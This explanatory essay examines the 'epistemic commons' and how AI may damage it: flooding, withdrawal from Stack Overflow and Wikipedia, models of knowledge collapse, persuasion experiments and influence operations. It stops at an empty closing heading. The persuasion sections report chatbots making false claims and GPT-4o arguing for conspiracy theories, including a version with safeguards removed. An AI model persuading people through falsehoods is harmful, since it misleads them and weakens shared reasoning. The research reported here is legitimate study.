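# The epistemic commons and how AI may damage it

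## What is the epistemic commons, and where does the term come from?

The epistemic commons is the stock of evidence and ideas that a society shares, and the spaces, norms and institutions that maintain it. "Epistemic" means relating to knowledge, and a commons is a resource that a community shares and maintains, like a village pasture. The epistemic commons includes libraries, scientific journals, newspapers and Wikipedia, as well as less tangible things, such as the expectation that a newspaper will correct its errors. Media scholars and philosophers used the phrase before anyone applied it to AI. Since 2023, writers on AI governance have used it to discuss a gradual loss in a society's ability to find things out and agree on what it has found, a harm that is hard to attribute to any single false text or user.

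People rely on this shared stock more than they notice. The psychologists Leon Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked volunteers to rate, from one to seven, how well they understood everyday objects such as zippers and flush toilets, and then to explain in detail how the objects work. Many could not, and they lowered their ratings sharply afterwards. The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi, who retells the experiment in *Why It's OK to Speak Your Mind* (2021), thinks people overestimate their understanding partly because the explanation is one search away, so they count it among the things they know. This does little harm with a zipper, since anyone can check the explanation against a jacket, but hardly anyone can check for themselves whether a vaccine is safe or what caused a recession.

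### Three definitions

The earliest of the three main definitions comes from the Finnish media scholar Hannu Nieminen. In *A Short History of the Epistemic Commons* (2014), he used the term for areas of shared knowledge and information that are open to all, though who counts as "all" is always negotiable. He took the word "commons" from medieval village land, which everyone could use and no one could claim alone until landowners fenced it off, from the 13th century in England and from the mid-18th in Finland. In his account, the knowledge commons grew for most of its history, as universities, the small portable presses of the Reformation, newspapers that developed from merchants' letters, and compulsory schooling each opened knowledge to more people. From the 1970s, he argues, governments weakened and privatised public institutions, and the expansion practically stopped. Nieminen therefore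 saw enclosure as the danger to the knowledge commons. He also counted aesthetic experience as part of the commons, which neither later definition mentions.

Joshi's book, published in March 2021, defines the commons as the evidence, ideas and perspectives that are "alive" in a community. Joshi imagines a teenager in a strict religious village where nobody takes evolution seriously. The local library has a copy of *On the Origin of Species*, so the knowledge is open to her in Nieminen's sense, but Joshi would count it as missing because no one around her discusses the arguments and she has little reason to go looking.

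In Joshi's account, social pressure depletes the shared stock of evidence. He illustrates this with an invented case about a dam. Three engineers all know that the materials are good and the structure is sound overall. Each also knows one worrying fact that the other two do not: heavy rain upstream, a defective spillway or poor upkeep of the outlet pipe. No single worry outweighs the reassuring facts, but all three together do. Each engineer therefore expects the dam to hold, as their own evidence supports. Because the dam is popular and doubters are unwelcome, each also expects that speaking up would only bring trouble. They stay silent, and the dam breaks. Studying the shared evidence more carefully would not have revealed the problem, because social pressure had kept the worrying facts out of it. Joshi's real cases are Chernobyl, where Soviet officials had strong incentives not to raise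 alarms, and the Bay of Pigs landing of 1961, whose doubters kept their reservations to themselves. He concludes that people have a duty, within limits, to say what they know, and that someone who never does so is a free rider, like a roommate who never washes the dishes.

The Consilience Project (2021), an online publication about how societies make sense of the world, described a healthy epistemic commons as a public sphere in which widely trusted norms, processes and institutions bring people to accept certain facts as true. Its glossary also includes the spaces, from town halls to Twitter, where people try to understand public issues together. On this view, a society could keep every book in its libraries and still lose its epistemic commons if its members no longer agreed on whom to trust to settle questions of fact.

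Writers on AI quote this last version, which is probably why the phrase is associated with the Project. The Project popularised the phrase but did not coin it. The P2P Foundation's wiki entry *Epistemic Commons* dates the Project's essay to February 27, 2021, seven years after Nieminen's article. Joshi's book came out only weeks after the essay, so it is very unlikely to have borrowed from it.

### From "information ecology" to information war

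The Project came to the phrase from a different metaphor, the "information ecology". Daniel Schmachtenberger, a social philosopher who later helped launch the Project, used it in *War on Sensemaking*, a long talk he gave in 2019 for the online channel Rebel Wisdom. He meant everything that reaches people from governments, advertisers, neighbours and social media, and he thought it was broken. His circle uses "sensemaking" to mean how people and groups interpret information so that they can decide and act.

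The most useful part of the talk distinguishes between being truthful, being true and being representative. A speaker is truthful if he says what he believes, even if he is wrong. A set of statements can be truthful and true and still mislead if it is unrepresentative because of what it leaves out. Schmachtenberger's example was drug research. A company can patent a synthetic molecule but not a natural one, so the money goes into trials of synthetic drugs. Those trials may all be accurate, but a reader who compares the amount of evidence for drugs and for herbs will still get a false picture.

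He explained the damage in economic terms. People who can gain by steering others' beliefs have a reason to distort the truth, and their distortions pollute the information everyone uses, much as a factory's smoke pollutes a town's air. He thought this pollution was worse than the physical kind in one respect, because everybody contributes to it, even the author who praises a friend's weak book. He argued for these claims but did not measure them, and he cited no study when he said that about half the articles in famous medical journals turn out within five years to be mostly inaccurate.

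By 2021 the metaphor had changed from an ecology to a commons, and the complaint had grown into a theory of democracy. The Consilience Project's *About the Project* lists Schmachtenberger under "Project Strategy", though the Project's articles carry no individual names. The Project starts from the premise that whoever holds power needs accurate information. An absolute monarchy can get by if the monarch and his advisers reason well, and a one-party state can if the party leadership does. In a democracy, millions of voters have to be able to make sense of things, and they can only do that through shared institutions. If those institutions fail, voters choose the wrong remedies, their uninformed consent means little, and power gathers in a few hands with no one able to stop it. As evidence, the Project cited Weimar Germany, the Second Spanish Republic, and more recently Iraq and Afghanistan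 as democracies that lacked the culture to sustain them. These cases fit the argument, but they also fit explanations that have nothing to do with knowledge, such as economic depression, civil war and foreign occupation, and the essay doesn't try to tell these apart.

The 2021 essay blames social media whose workings users cannot see, a university system with a few winners and many losers, and partisan news conglomerates that had benefited from the collapse of local papers. It does not blame generative AI, and ChatGPT was released more than a year and a half later.

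In a companion article on information war, The Consilience Project made a much stronger claim. It argued that propaganda is an arms race that, like the nuclear one, leads to mutually assured destruction, in this case the total collapse of the epistemic commons for every side. The reasoning is that propagandists lose their own ability to tell what is true. Leaders who run large deception operations cannot trust their own intelligence officers, whose trade is manipulation, their experts, who have lived on manipulated information all their lives, or anything that comes from abroad. The article's examples are Stalin's last years and cases in which the CIA and the KGB misled their own governments about how well their campaigns were going. It already mentions bots and deep fakes. It also notes that much effective propaganda is true. For example, the emails that Russian agents stole and published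 in 2016 were not simply forgeries, and a fact-checker would have passed them.

The nuclear comparison is only partly right. Deterrence works because each side can see what it would lose, and how quickly. When trust decays slowly, nobody gets that warning, so even if the Project is right that everyone loses in the end, that doesn't mean anyone will back away in time.

### The phrase enters AI governance

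In March 2023, about four months after the release of ChatGPT, Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, applied the idea to generative AI in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*. The paper is mainly about the "digital commons", meaning shared online resources such as wikis, openly licensed images, public code and discussion forums, plus the cables, standards bodies and software libraries that support them. It quotes the Consilience definition at one point, to support the claim that democracy rests on this commons.

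Their central observation is that the relation runs both ways. Developers train generative models on the commons, on Wikipedia, on books, on billions of Reddit comments, and the models then put material back into it faster than people can write, at a quality nobody knows. Of the seven risks that Huang and Siddarth list, they tie four most directly to the commons:

- Cheap, low-quality text and images may poison the information sphere, all the more because the errors are often subtle.
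- The models may erode self-determination and democracy, through personalised persuasion and also because small teams decide what the models will and won't produce.
- Content may become more alike if it comes from one or a few widely used models.
- People may lose the incentive to contribute. Someone who asks a chatbot never visits the Wikipedia page behind the answer (the "paradox of reuse"), and an artist may stop posting work that will train a competitor.

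The other three, which concern economic concentration, labour and unpredictable behaviour by highly capable systems, are less relevant to the epistemic commons. Huang and Siddarth acknowledged that researchers had studied very few of these risks for generative models, and none extensively. Some of their best examples predate chatbots. Wikipedia's Scots edition contained plainly wrong Scots, bots had written most of the articles in Cebuano and Swedish, and language models trained on such pages performed worse as a result.

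As remedies, they proposed that consortia, not run by AI companies alone, monitor and audit models and set standards. They also proposed norms or rules under which the companies would give high-quality data back to the commons. People and organisations that supply training data or feedback would get a stake in the resulting models or a say over them.

Researchers at Google DeepMind cited Huang and Siddarth in 2024 and again in a 2026 paper on AI systems as epistemic agents.

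### Commons or ecosystem?

Many writers also use the term "information ecosystem", often alongside "epistemic commons", to mean the producers, channels and users of information and the links between them. "Information ecology" is an older phrase for much the same thing, and some scholars also use it for a way of doing research. Alicia Wanless of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described that approach to Jon Bateman in a podcast, *Why Information Refuses to Be Controlled* (2025). She said that analysts move from one threat to the next, such as from extremism to disinformation, and jump to conclusions about causes because they have never studied the system as a whole.

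All these terms refer to the same system, but "commons", unlike "ecosystem", also implies that people have obligations to it. A commons has members who own it jointly, have to maintain it, and can cheat by taking without contributing. Whether that implication is warranted depends on how similar the system is to a pasture or a fishery.

At first sight, the epistemic commons is a poor fit for what economists call a common-pool resource, which is hard to fence off and leaves less for others when one person uses it. Fish fit this definition, but facts are "non-rival": a million people can look up the boiling point of water without using it up. Huang and Siddarth are inconsistent on this point, defining common-pool resources as rival and a few paragraphs later calling digital goods non-rivalrous. Following earlier work on the digital commons, they list undersupply, inadequate legal frameworks,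 pollution, poor quality and poor findability as threats, but not overuse. Joshi's comparison with overfishing has the same weakness, because his engineers contributed too little to the common stock rather than taking too much from it.

But facts are of little use without attention, the capacity to check them, trust, and the will to contribute, all of which can run out. An hour that a reader gives to one page is unavailable for any other. A journal has only so many willing reviewers, and a false submission takes up their time just as a good one does. A forger who passes off fake photographs as news also damages the credibility of honest photographers. Reading Wikipedia through a chatbot does not wear out the articles, but it may draw away visitors who would have become editors. The commons worth worrying about is mostly this supply of effort and good faith, and the language of upkeep and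 free riding fits it well.

The comparison also shows that remedies can conflict. Huang and Siddarth expect that people who dislike having their work used to train AI models will move it to private services that no one can scrape. That protects individual artists, but it also encloses the commons, which is what Nieminen feared.

### Objections to the metaphor

Critics object that nature metaphors carry hidden political assumptions. The media scholar Anthony Nadler explained why in a Columbia Journalism Review interview, *The limitations of the 'news ecosystem' metaphor* (2021). He had begun following the phrase "news ecosystem" after a 2009 speech promised that online journalism would grow abundantly once the old outlets had declined. He argued that people who think of news as an ecosystem assume that competition between individuals leads to flourishing by itself, and overlook the laws and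 business decisions that shape that competition. He preferred the term "built environment".

A day later the environmental scholar Adrian Ivakhiv replied that Nadler's objection applies to popular ecology, not to the science (*In defense of ecological metaphor*, 2021). Ecologists, he points out, do not assume that ecosystems settle into a stable final state or that competition produces the greatest good of the whole. He says political and economic decisions are part of the ecology of media, not something outside it. This answers Nadler on the theory, but the metaphor will still mislead readers who have the popular picture in mind. "Commons" is less open to this problem, because a commons needs rules and someone has to make them.

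It is more vulnerable to a second criticism, that talk of damage implies a healthy past. History News Network's *Selling the Story of Disinformation* reprints the opening of a 2021 *Harper's* essay by the journalist Joseph Bernstein. Bernstein describes a mid-century American who trusts his three television networks and lives in a kind of Eden, but only because he never hears the red-baiting radio preachers who reach millions, or notices that the media hardly cover people who don't look like him. Nieminen had already warned against nostalgia for the 1960s and 1970s.

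The best reply is that the commons can be damaged even if it was never in good condition. Stein makes a version of this argument against Bernstein in *A corrective to the disinfo corrective*. Stein argues that every mass medium has carried far-right propaganda, but that it reached mainstream prominence only in the last decade or so, so something about the technology probably changed. The history is less certain than Stein suggests, given how mainstream McCarthyism was in the 1950s, and timing alone is weak evidence of cause. The logic is still sound, but it means that anyone who says AI is degrading the commons has to say what has become worse and since when.

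Bernstein's other point is harder to answer. In a passage that the blog beSpacific excerpted, he calls disinformation research "a kind of EPA for content", after the US Environmental Protection Agency, and observes that it has to treat some changes in belief as bad "by some standard". That raises the question of whose standard to use, and the Consilience Project concedes that what people label misinformation often depends on their politics. The definitions of the epistemic commons lead to different judgments here. Suppose a platform removes a claim that most experts reject. This may help maintain the commons if, like the Project, you care most about trusted institutions and agreement on facts. On Joshi's view, the removal may itself be the damage, because people who share a blind spot would see only a consensus that nobody dares to question.

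One partial solution is to judge conduct rather than content, for example whether speakers disguise who they are, whether publishers correct their mistakes, and whether people with unwelcome evidence can get a hearing. People who disagree about vaccines or immigration might still agree on rules like these. But the rules would miss some problems, such as Schmachtenberger's example of companies that run honest trials of the drugs they can patent and none of the herbs they can't.

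## Does AI-generated content crowd out reliable knowledge and the people who produce it?

AI could crowd out reliable knowledge in two ways. Easily generated text could bury good work under more material than anyone can check, which writers on the subject call flooding. People who get their answers from a model could also stop visiting shared sources and contributing to them, so that less good work is produced. Researchers have found a lot of AI text and some withdrawal from shared sources, but they have not shown that the total stock of reliable knowledge is shrinking. Predictions that it could collapse come from mathematical models.

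### How flooding works

Flooding starts because a language model can write a passable article for almost no money, while finding out whether the article is right still takes time and expertise. A publisher who posts a thousand such articles keeps whatever visits and advertising revenue they attract. Readers, editors and search companies have to sort the good articles from the bad, and the publisher doesn't compensate them for that work. So each publisher has a reason to post more, even if all of them, as readers, would prefer less.

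A hypothetical example shows how much depends on readers' ability to sort reliable articles from unreliable ones. Suppose a pool of 100 articles contains 80 reliable ones, and publishers add 300 cheap articles, of which 75 are reliable. Readers have a filter that passes 90% of reliable articles and 10% of unreliable ones.

| Situation | Reliable articles | Unreliable articles | Share reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
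| Original pool | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Original pool, filtered | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| After the flood | 155 | 245 | 39% |
| After the flood, filtered | about 140 | about 25 | 85% |
| After the flood, with time to check only 100 articles | about 35 | about 6 | 85% |

The flood of AI-generated articles nearly doubles the number of reliable articles but halves their share. With the filter, readers get far more reliable articles than before and a somewhat higher proportion of unreliable ones, which many would accept. But if the people doing the filtering only have time to check 100 articles, picked at random, fewer than half as many reliable articles get through as before the flood. The harm therefore depends on how well the filter works and how many articles it can handle, as well as on the volume of text.

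Peer reviewers, Wikipedia editors and the volunteers who maintain open-source software all do this kind of filtering. In *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, the astrophysicist P. K. G. Williams (2026) compares their situation to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker sends a website so many requests that it can't serve anyone. Wikipedia now prohibits nearly all contributions written with the help of language models, and the preprint server arXiv has limited how often people can submit papers. Such rules protect the people who do the filtering by giving them less to review, but they also turn away some good work.

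### How much text is AI-generated?

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the newest figures for the web in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages that Common Crawl, an open archive of the public web, captured between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that about 24% of pages in the August 2026 crawl contained text that a model had written or edited. Since January 2025 the share has risen by about eight percentage points a year, nearly twice as fast as in the two years before.

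Their detectors made many mistakes. They ran an open version of Pangram on every page and Binoculars on pages with English text. They set Pangram to wrongly flag 1% of human writing in benchmark tests. But among pages from before 2022, when the web held hardly any AI text, it flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. It also missed more than a quarter of fully AI-written English text and nearly two-thirds of AI text in other languages.

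Researchers can correct for known error rates, however. If a detector flags a share *f* of all pages, wrongly flags a share *a* of human pages and catches a share *s* of AI pages, then the true share of AI pages is (*f* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*). Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction, with separate false-alarm rates for different kinds of page. Their figure of 33% for English-only pages is more reliable than their 17% for pages with no English, because more than half of the non-English pages were in languages they could not test the detectors on.

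The AI text is concentrated on sites that few others link to. On the least-linked sites, which include those of hair salons and roofing contractors, 27.5% of pages contained it. The figure was 11.6% on the most-linked sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and about 6% on .gov and .edu sites. An AI-written home page for a hair salon does little damage to shared knowledge, so the total of 24% sounds worse than it is. However, obscure pages still turn up in searches and in the training data of later models.

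Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) conducted the main audit of newspapers, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They ran the commercial version of the AI-text detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in summer 2025. Pangram flagged about 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated. The rate was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones.

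Some of the authors work for Pangram's maker, which says the detector's false-alarm rate on news is 0.001%. Other evidence also suggests that false alarms are rare. Pangram flagged 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, and Visokay and colleagues found that a later version flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from before 2022. The detector may miss some AI text, so 9% is more likely to be too low than too high.

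For science, Williams cites counts of bad work rather than shares of AI text. These include more than ten thousand untrustworthy biomedical articles published in 2025 and 100 fabricated citations in papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Williams gives no detection method or error rate for either count. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) also describes AI-generated manuscripts arriving faster than people can review them.

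The share of text that is AI-generated doesn't measure how much text is false. The web study counts a page as AI text even if a person wrote it and a model polished it, and people write plenty of falsehoods without AI. Russell and colleagues checked 100 newspaper articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human by hand. They found at least one made-up or wrong claim, such as an invented quotation, in 41 of the AI-labelled articles and 5 of the human-labelled ones. AI may not be the only reason for this big difference, because the small papers that use AI most may also have the fewest editors.

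### What happens when checking is cheap

Mathematics is the exception because a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far more than any referee could read. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its library of proofs, still certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks, as they explain in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

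A flood of bad proofs in Lean would do little harm, because the checker would reject them with almost no human effort. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean and work out what they can learn from the proof, but that is a much smaller job than checking millions of steps. Most knowledge has no such checker. For example, no program can establish that a mayor said what the local paper reports.

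### Withdrawal from shared sites

The best evidence that contributors are withdrawing comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) reports that activity there fell by about 25% relative to comparable sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The comparison sites included Russian and Chinese counterparts, according to *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025). People in Russia and China could not easily get ChatGPT, so if programmers everywhere had grown tired of forums, activity should have dropped on those sites too.

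The fall has continued since. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) reports that activity is back to levels last seen years earlier. *From Competition to Collaboration* (Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat, 2026) cites research finding that the remaining questions have become harder, which suggests that people now go to the forum with questions a chatbot can't answer. In principle, the effect could have gone the other way, because models might help members answer more of each other's questions, as *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) points out.

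Wikipedia has a milder version of the same problem. Research from 2025 found that people read and wrote fewer articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. AI companies' crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk, have also made the site more expensive to run. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, said that crawlers accounted for 65% of its most expensive traffic, and that the bandwidth it needed for images and other media had grown by half since January 2024.

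These numbers don't prove that anyone knows less. Kallel and El Louadi note that the reasoning that used to happen on Stack Overflow may have moved to private chats and company wikis, where researchers can't see it. A programmer who solves a problem in a private chat loses nothing, but the next person with the same problem can't find the answer by searching, so the move itself is a loss to the commons. The size of that loss depends on whether the next person can get an equally good answer from a model.

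### A model of knowledge collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes how AI could reduce what people add to general knowledge. The paper distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who puts effort into a hard case learns about the patient and also adds a little to what all doctors know, but she benefits directly only from what she learns about the patient. If an AI can tell her about the patient, she makes less effort and adds less to general knowledge.

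The main equation tracks the stock of general knowledge, *X*, from one period to the next:

1/Xₜ₊₁ = 1/(Xₜ + λ·I·eₜ) + Σ²

Here *X* measures how precisely a community knows the facts that everyone needs, *e* is each person's effort, *I* is the size of the group that pools what it learns, and λ is how much public knowledge a unit of effort yields. The last term, Σ², is how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete.

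As an example with invented numbers, if *X* is 1, the group's effort adds 1, and Σ² is 0.5, the stock stays at 1. If AI advice halves the effort and effort then stays at that level, the stock drops to 0.86 in the next period and eventually settles near 0.78. In the model, though, effort would keep falling, because general knowledge makes it worthwhile to study one's own case. As the stock shrinks, people try less, and the stock shrinks further.

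Whether this spiral ends at zero depends on how strongly people's effort responds to its reward, which economists measure as an elasticity. The critical value is four, at which a 10% fall in the reward cuts effort by about a third. This is the threshold because sustaining *X* near zero takes effort proportional to *X*², and with an elasticity above four, people's actual effort falls faster than that.

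Below four, more accurate AI reduces general knowledge, but no finite level of accuracy eliminates it. Above four, general knowledge falls to zero in any society that starts with too little of it, and in every society once AI accuracy passes a threshold. Good advice about particular cases doesn't make up for the loss, because the model assumes that such advice is worthless to people with no general knowledge.

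Long-run welfare therefore rises with AI accuracy up to a point and then falls. Acemoglu and colleagues draw two policy conclusions. One is to make AI advice deliberately less accurate, which they call "garbling". If the stock of knowledge is low, a regulator would first block AI advice until people had rebuilt the stock, and then permanently cap AI accuracy at the best level. The other is to improve how people pool what they learn. Better pooling always helps in the main model, but it gives limited protection, because the AI accuracy a society can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of the pooling group's size.

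### Objections to the model

Kallel and El Louadi point out that the collapse result depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured. They expect it to vary widely. Doctors and lawyers have licences and reputations to protect, so they may keep learning however good the AI gets, while someone who just wants a script to work may not bother. The lack of a measurement seems to me the decisive weakness of the model as a forecast, though it does not affect the model's logic.

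Kallel and El Louadi also object that AI in the model only recycles general knowledge. They point to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins. The proof that the Lean community certified is another counterexample, since any mathematician can now build on it. Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. In one extension of the model, AI adds a steady flow of general knowledge, as it can in fields like formal proof. The stock of general knowledge then never reaches zero, but more accurate personal advice still lowers it. The extension doesn't cover AI that makes more and more discoveries as it improves, and those discoveries could outweigh the lost human effort.

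Garbling makes a product worse, so no company wants to do it, and a country that forced its companies to do it would fall behind others. Kallel and El Louadi therefore prefer better pooling of knowledge that people have checked, which is a much more practical policy.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Hollis Robbins argues that everyone in the model learns only for private benefit, whereas real societies also have experienced people whose main work is to maintain and pass on what others need to know. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who in many societies provide for children who are not their own. AI advice doesn't remove these people's reason to contribute, so adding even a few of them to the model keeps general knowledge above zero.

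The mathematics is right, but a stock above zero can still be very low. Also, if AI discourages today's beginners from learning, there will be fewer experts in thirty years to play the grandmother's part.

### Who pays for the news?

Newspapers may also cut back on reporting because AI reduces their revenue. Traditionally, news attracted readers, and readers attracted advertisers. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, model publishers that earn money only from visits. When AI summaries replace those visits, publishers lose revenue and produce less truthful news. AI also makes lies cheaper to produce relative to the truth, which raises the share of lies when enough readers can't tell the difference. AI's errors protect publishers for now, because readers still need to check the source. An AI reliable enough to make checking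 unnecessary could remove the incentive to report long before it could do the reporting itself. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet have not estimated how large these effects are, and they leave out subscriptions, which might reduce publishers' losses.

### Enclosure

Williams argues that the greater danger to science is enclosure, the turning of a commons into private wealth, which Nieminen also feared. In Williams's account, English villagers lost their common land to landowners, not to overuse, and with it they lost the way of life that depended on it. Scientific publishers have long wanted to enclose research in a similar way, but they never controlled the researchers who write the papers. Williams thinks AI changes this, because AI companies can turn the whole literature into a private product, while the spam their tools make possible wears out the reviewers and editors who maintain the commons.

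AI companies hope for trillions of dollars in revenue. Williams estimates that payments to the people who built the commons total in the low billions, mostly from Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with book authors.

The comparison with land is imperfect, as Williams admits, because a paper is still available after a model trains on it. AI companies also contribute knowledge, including new mathematics. The argument works better as a warning about dependence. If scientists relied mainly on a few companies' models to find, judge and write papers, those companies could set the terms on which people use knowledge that is nominally free to all.

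Huang and Siddarth expected people to move their work out of AI companies' reach, and that has begun. Noroozian and colleagues report that more and more websites try to keep crawlers out, often with a simple text file that distinguishes poorly between an AI company and a library. A site that uses such a file to protect its work from AI training may also disappear from web archives and the data that researchers rely on.

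## Do persuasive AI systems and reliance on a few models weaken collective reasoning?

A society could keep all its reliable knowledge and still get worse at reasoning with it. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways AI might cause this. AI could persuade or manipulate people. It could encourage cognitive offloading, in which people let a tool do thinking they would otherwise do themselves. It could also create feedback loops, in which people and AI systems learn from each other's output and come to draw on a narrower range of ideas. The paper's 30 authors include many of the researchers who ran the main experiments on AI persuasion.

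The evidence for these mechanisms is uneven. Randomised experiments show that chatbots can change people's minds, towards falsehood as well as truth, but these experiments measured individual opinions and did not test how well groups reason. Much of the evidence on offloading is correlational, and the evidence that feedback loops do harm comes mainly from mathematical models and simulations. Yang and colleagues also expect the three mechanisms to make one another worse, but they have not shown this empirically.

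### How persuasive are chatbots?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK chatted with one of 19 models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Compared with a control group, a conversation of about nine minutes moved opinion by 9.4 points on average. The most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move it by an estimated 15.9 points.

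Tailoring arguments to each person, which many people worry AI will do, added less than half a point to persuasion. Using ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Facts, or claims that looked like facts, had a larger effect. Models told to supply information were 27% more persuasive than models told simply to be persuasive.

The more persuasive settings also tended to be less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to supply information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive settings, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, against an average of 16%. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, though. One model made more false claims when told to make facts up, but it was no more persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims.

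Chatbots can also shift support for candidates. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, which found larger effects than video adverts usually have. In the American experiment, a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her in about six minutes (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). About a third of the effect remained after more than a month. The chatbots made more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-wing positions (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*).

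By 2026, AI was more persuasive than even elite debaters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes, but AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did. AI also raised an extra 21 pence per person for charity out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human typing speed, its advantage over the debaters disappeared, which suggests that it had been more persuasive because it made more claims.

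Five to ten months later, the shift in opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

### Does the truth have an advantage?

Persuasive AI would be good for the commons if it worked better for true claims than for false ones. In an encouraging early result, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports that they credited this partly to the model's knowledge of obscure versions of each theory.

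Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, then tested the opposite direction. Their 3,996 American participants each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. Three of the four experiments used versions of GPT-4o:

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | Share of false claims when it argued for |
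|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Standard, with instructions to be accurate | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% |

The model was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at refuting them when it wasn't instructed to be accurate, and the standard safeguards made almost no difference. Instructing it to be accurate removed most of its ability to mislead people but barely reduced its ability to correct false beliefs. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

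The researchers also told the misled participants about the deception and had the AI rebut its own false claims. The participants' belief then fell below its starting level. This shows that people can recover, but outside an experiment there may be nobody to tell them they were misled.

Participants in the 2026 persuasion experiments were poor at spotting false claims. The share of a speaker's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought the speaker had lied or made things up. If people can't tell true claims from false ones, the accuracy of persuasive AI depends mostly on those who build and deploy it.

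### From changed minds to group reasoning

Changing people's minds does not necessarily damage collective reasoning, since a group whose members give up false beliefs because of good evidence is reasoning well. Jones and Bergen distinguish rational persuasion, which uses open argument and evidence, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. A ten-point shift in people's views could come from rational persuasion, manipulation or both.

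Individual effects also don't add up to group effects in a simple way. Suppose that 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and that each of them, judging independently, has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. Now suppose that they all ask the same chatbot, which is right 80% of the time, and vote as it advises. Every voter has become more reliable, but the majority is now right only 80% of the time, because everyone makes the same mistakes together. An experiment that measured individual accuracy would record a success. (A chatbot that was right 99% of the time would help the group as well.)

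To show that persuasive AI damages collective reasoning, researchers would need to know who hears which arguments, how much the effects of rival campaigns cancel out, and whether people pass on what they come to believe. Limited evidence on the last point is reassuring. When Costello and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts, conversations that refuted conspiracy theories greatly improved the posts, while those that promoted them had little effect.

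The experiments also had several minutes of each participant's full attention, which campaigners can't easily get from strangers. Participants were paid volunteers, and in the election experiments they knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) noted.

### What have influence campaigns achieved?

Real campaigns have so far looked much less impressive than the experiments. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind two such campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

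The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Local recruits, who apparently did not know whom they were working for, produced much of the centre's published research. The operators used ChatGPT to help write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

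The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. They also generated batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies.

The parts that worked relied on old methods: a front organisation, unwitting employees, and editors who accepted articles from strangers. Mass-produced comments, which AI makes easiest to produce, achieved the least. OpenAI said the operations closely resembled those from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier. But it could report only on campaigns it had caught. A denial also shows only that a claim reached officials, and doesn't establish that many people believed it.

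### The sceptics' case

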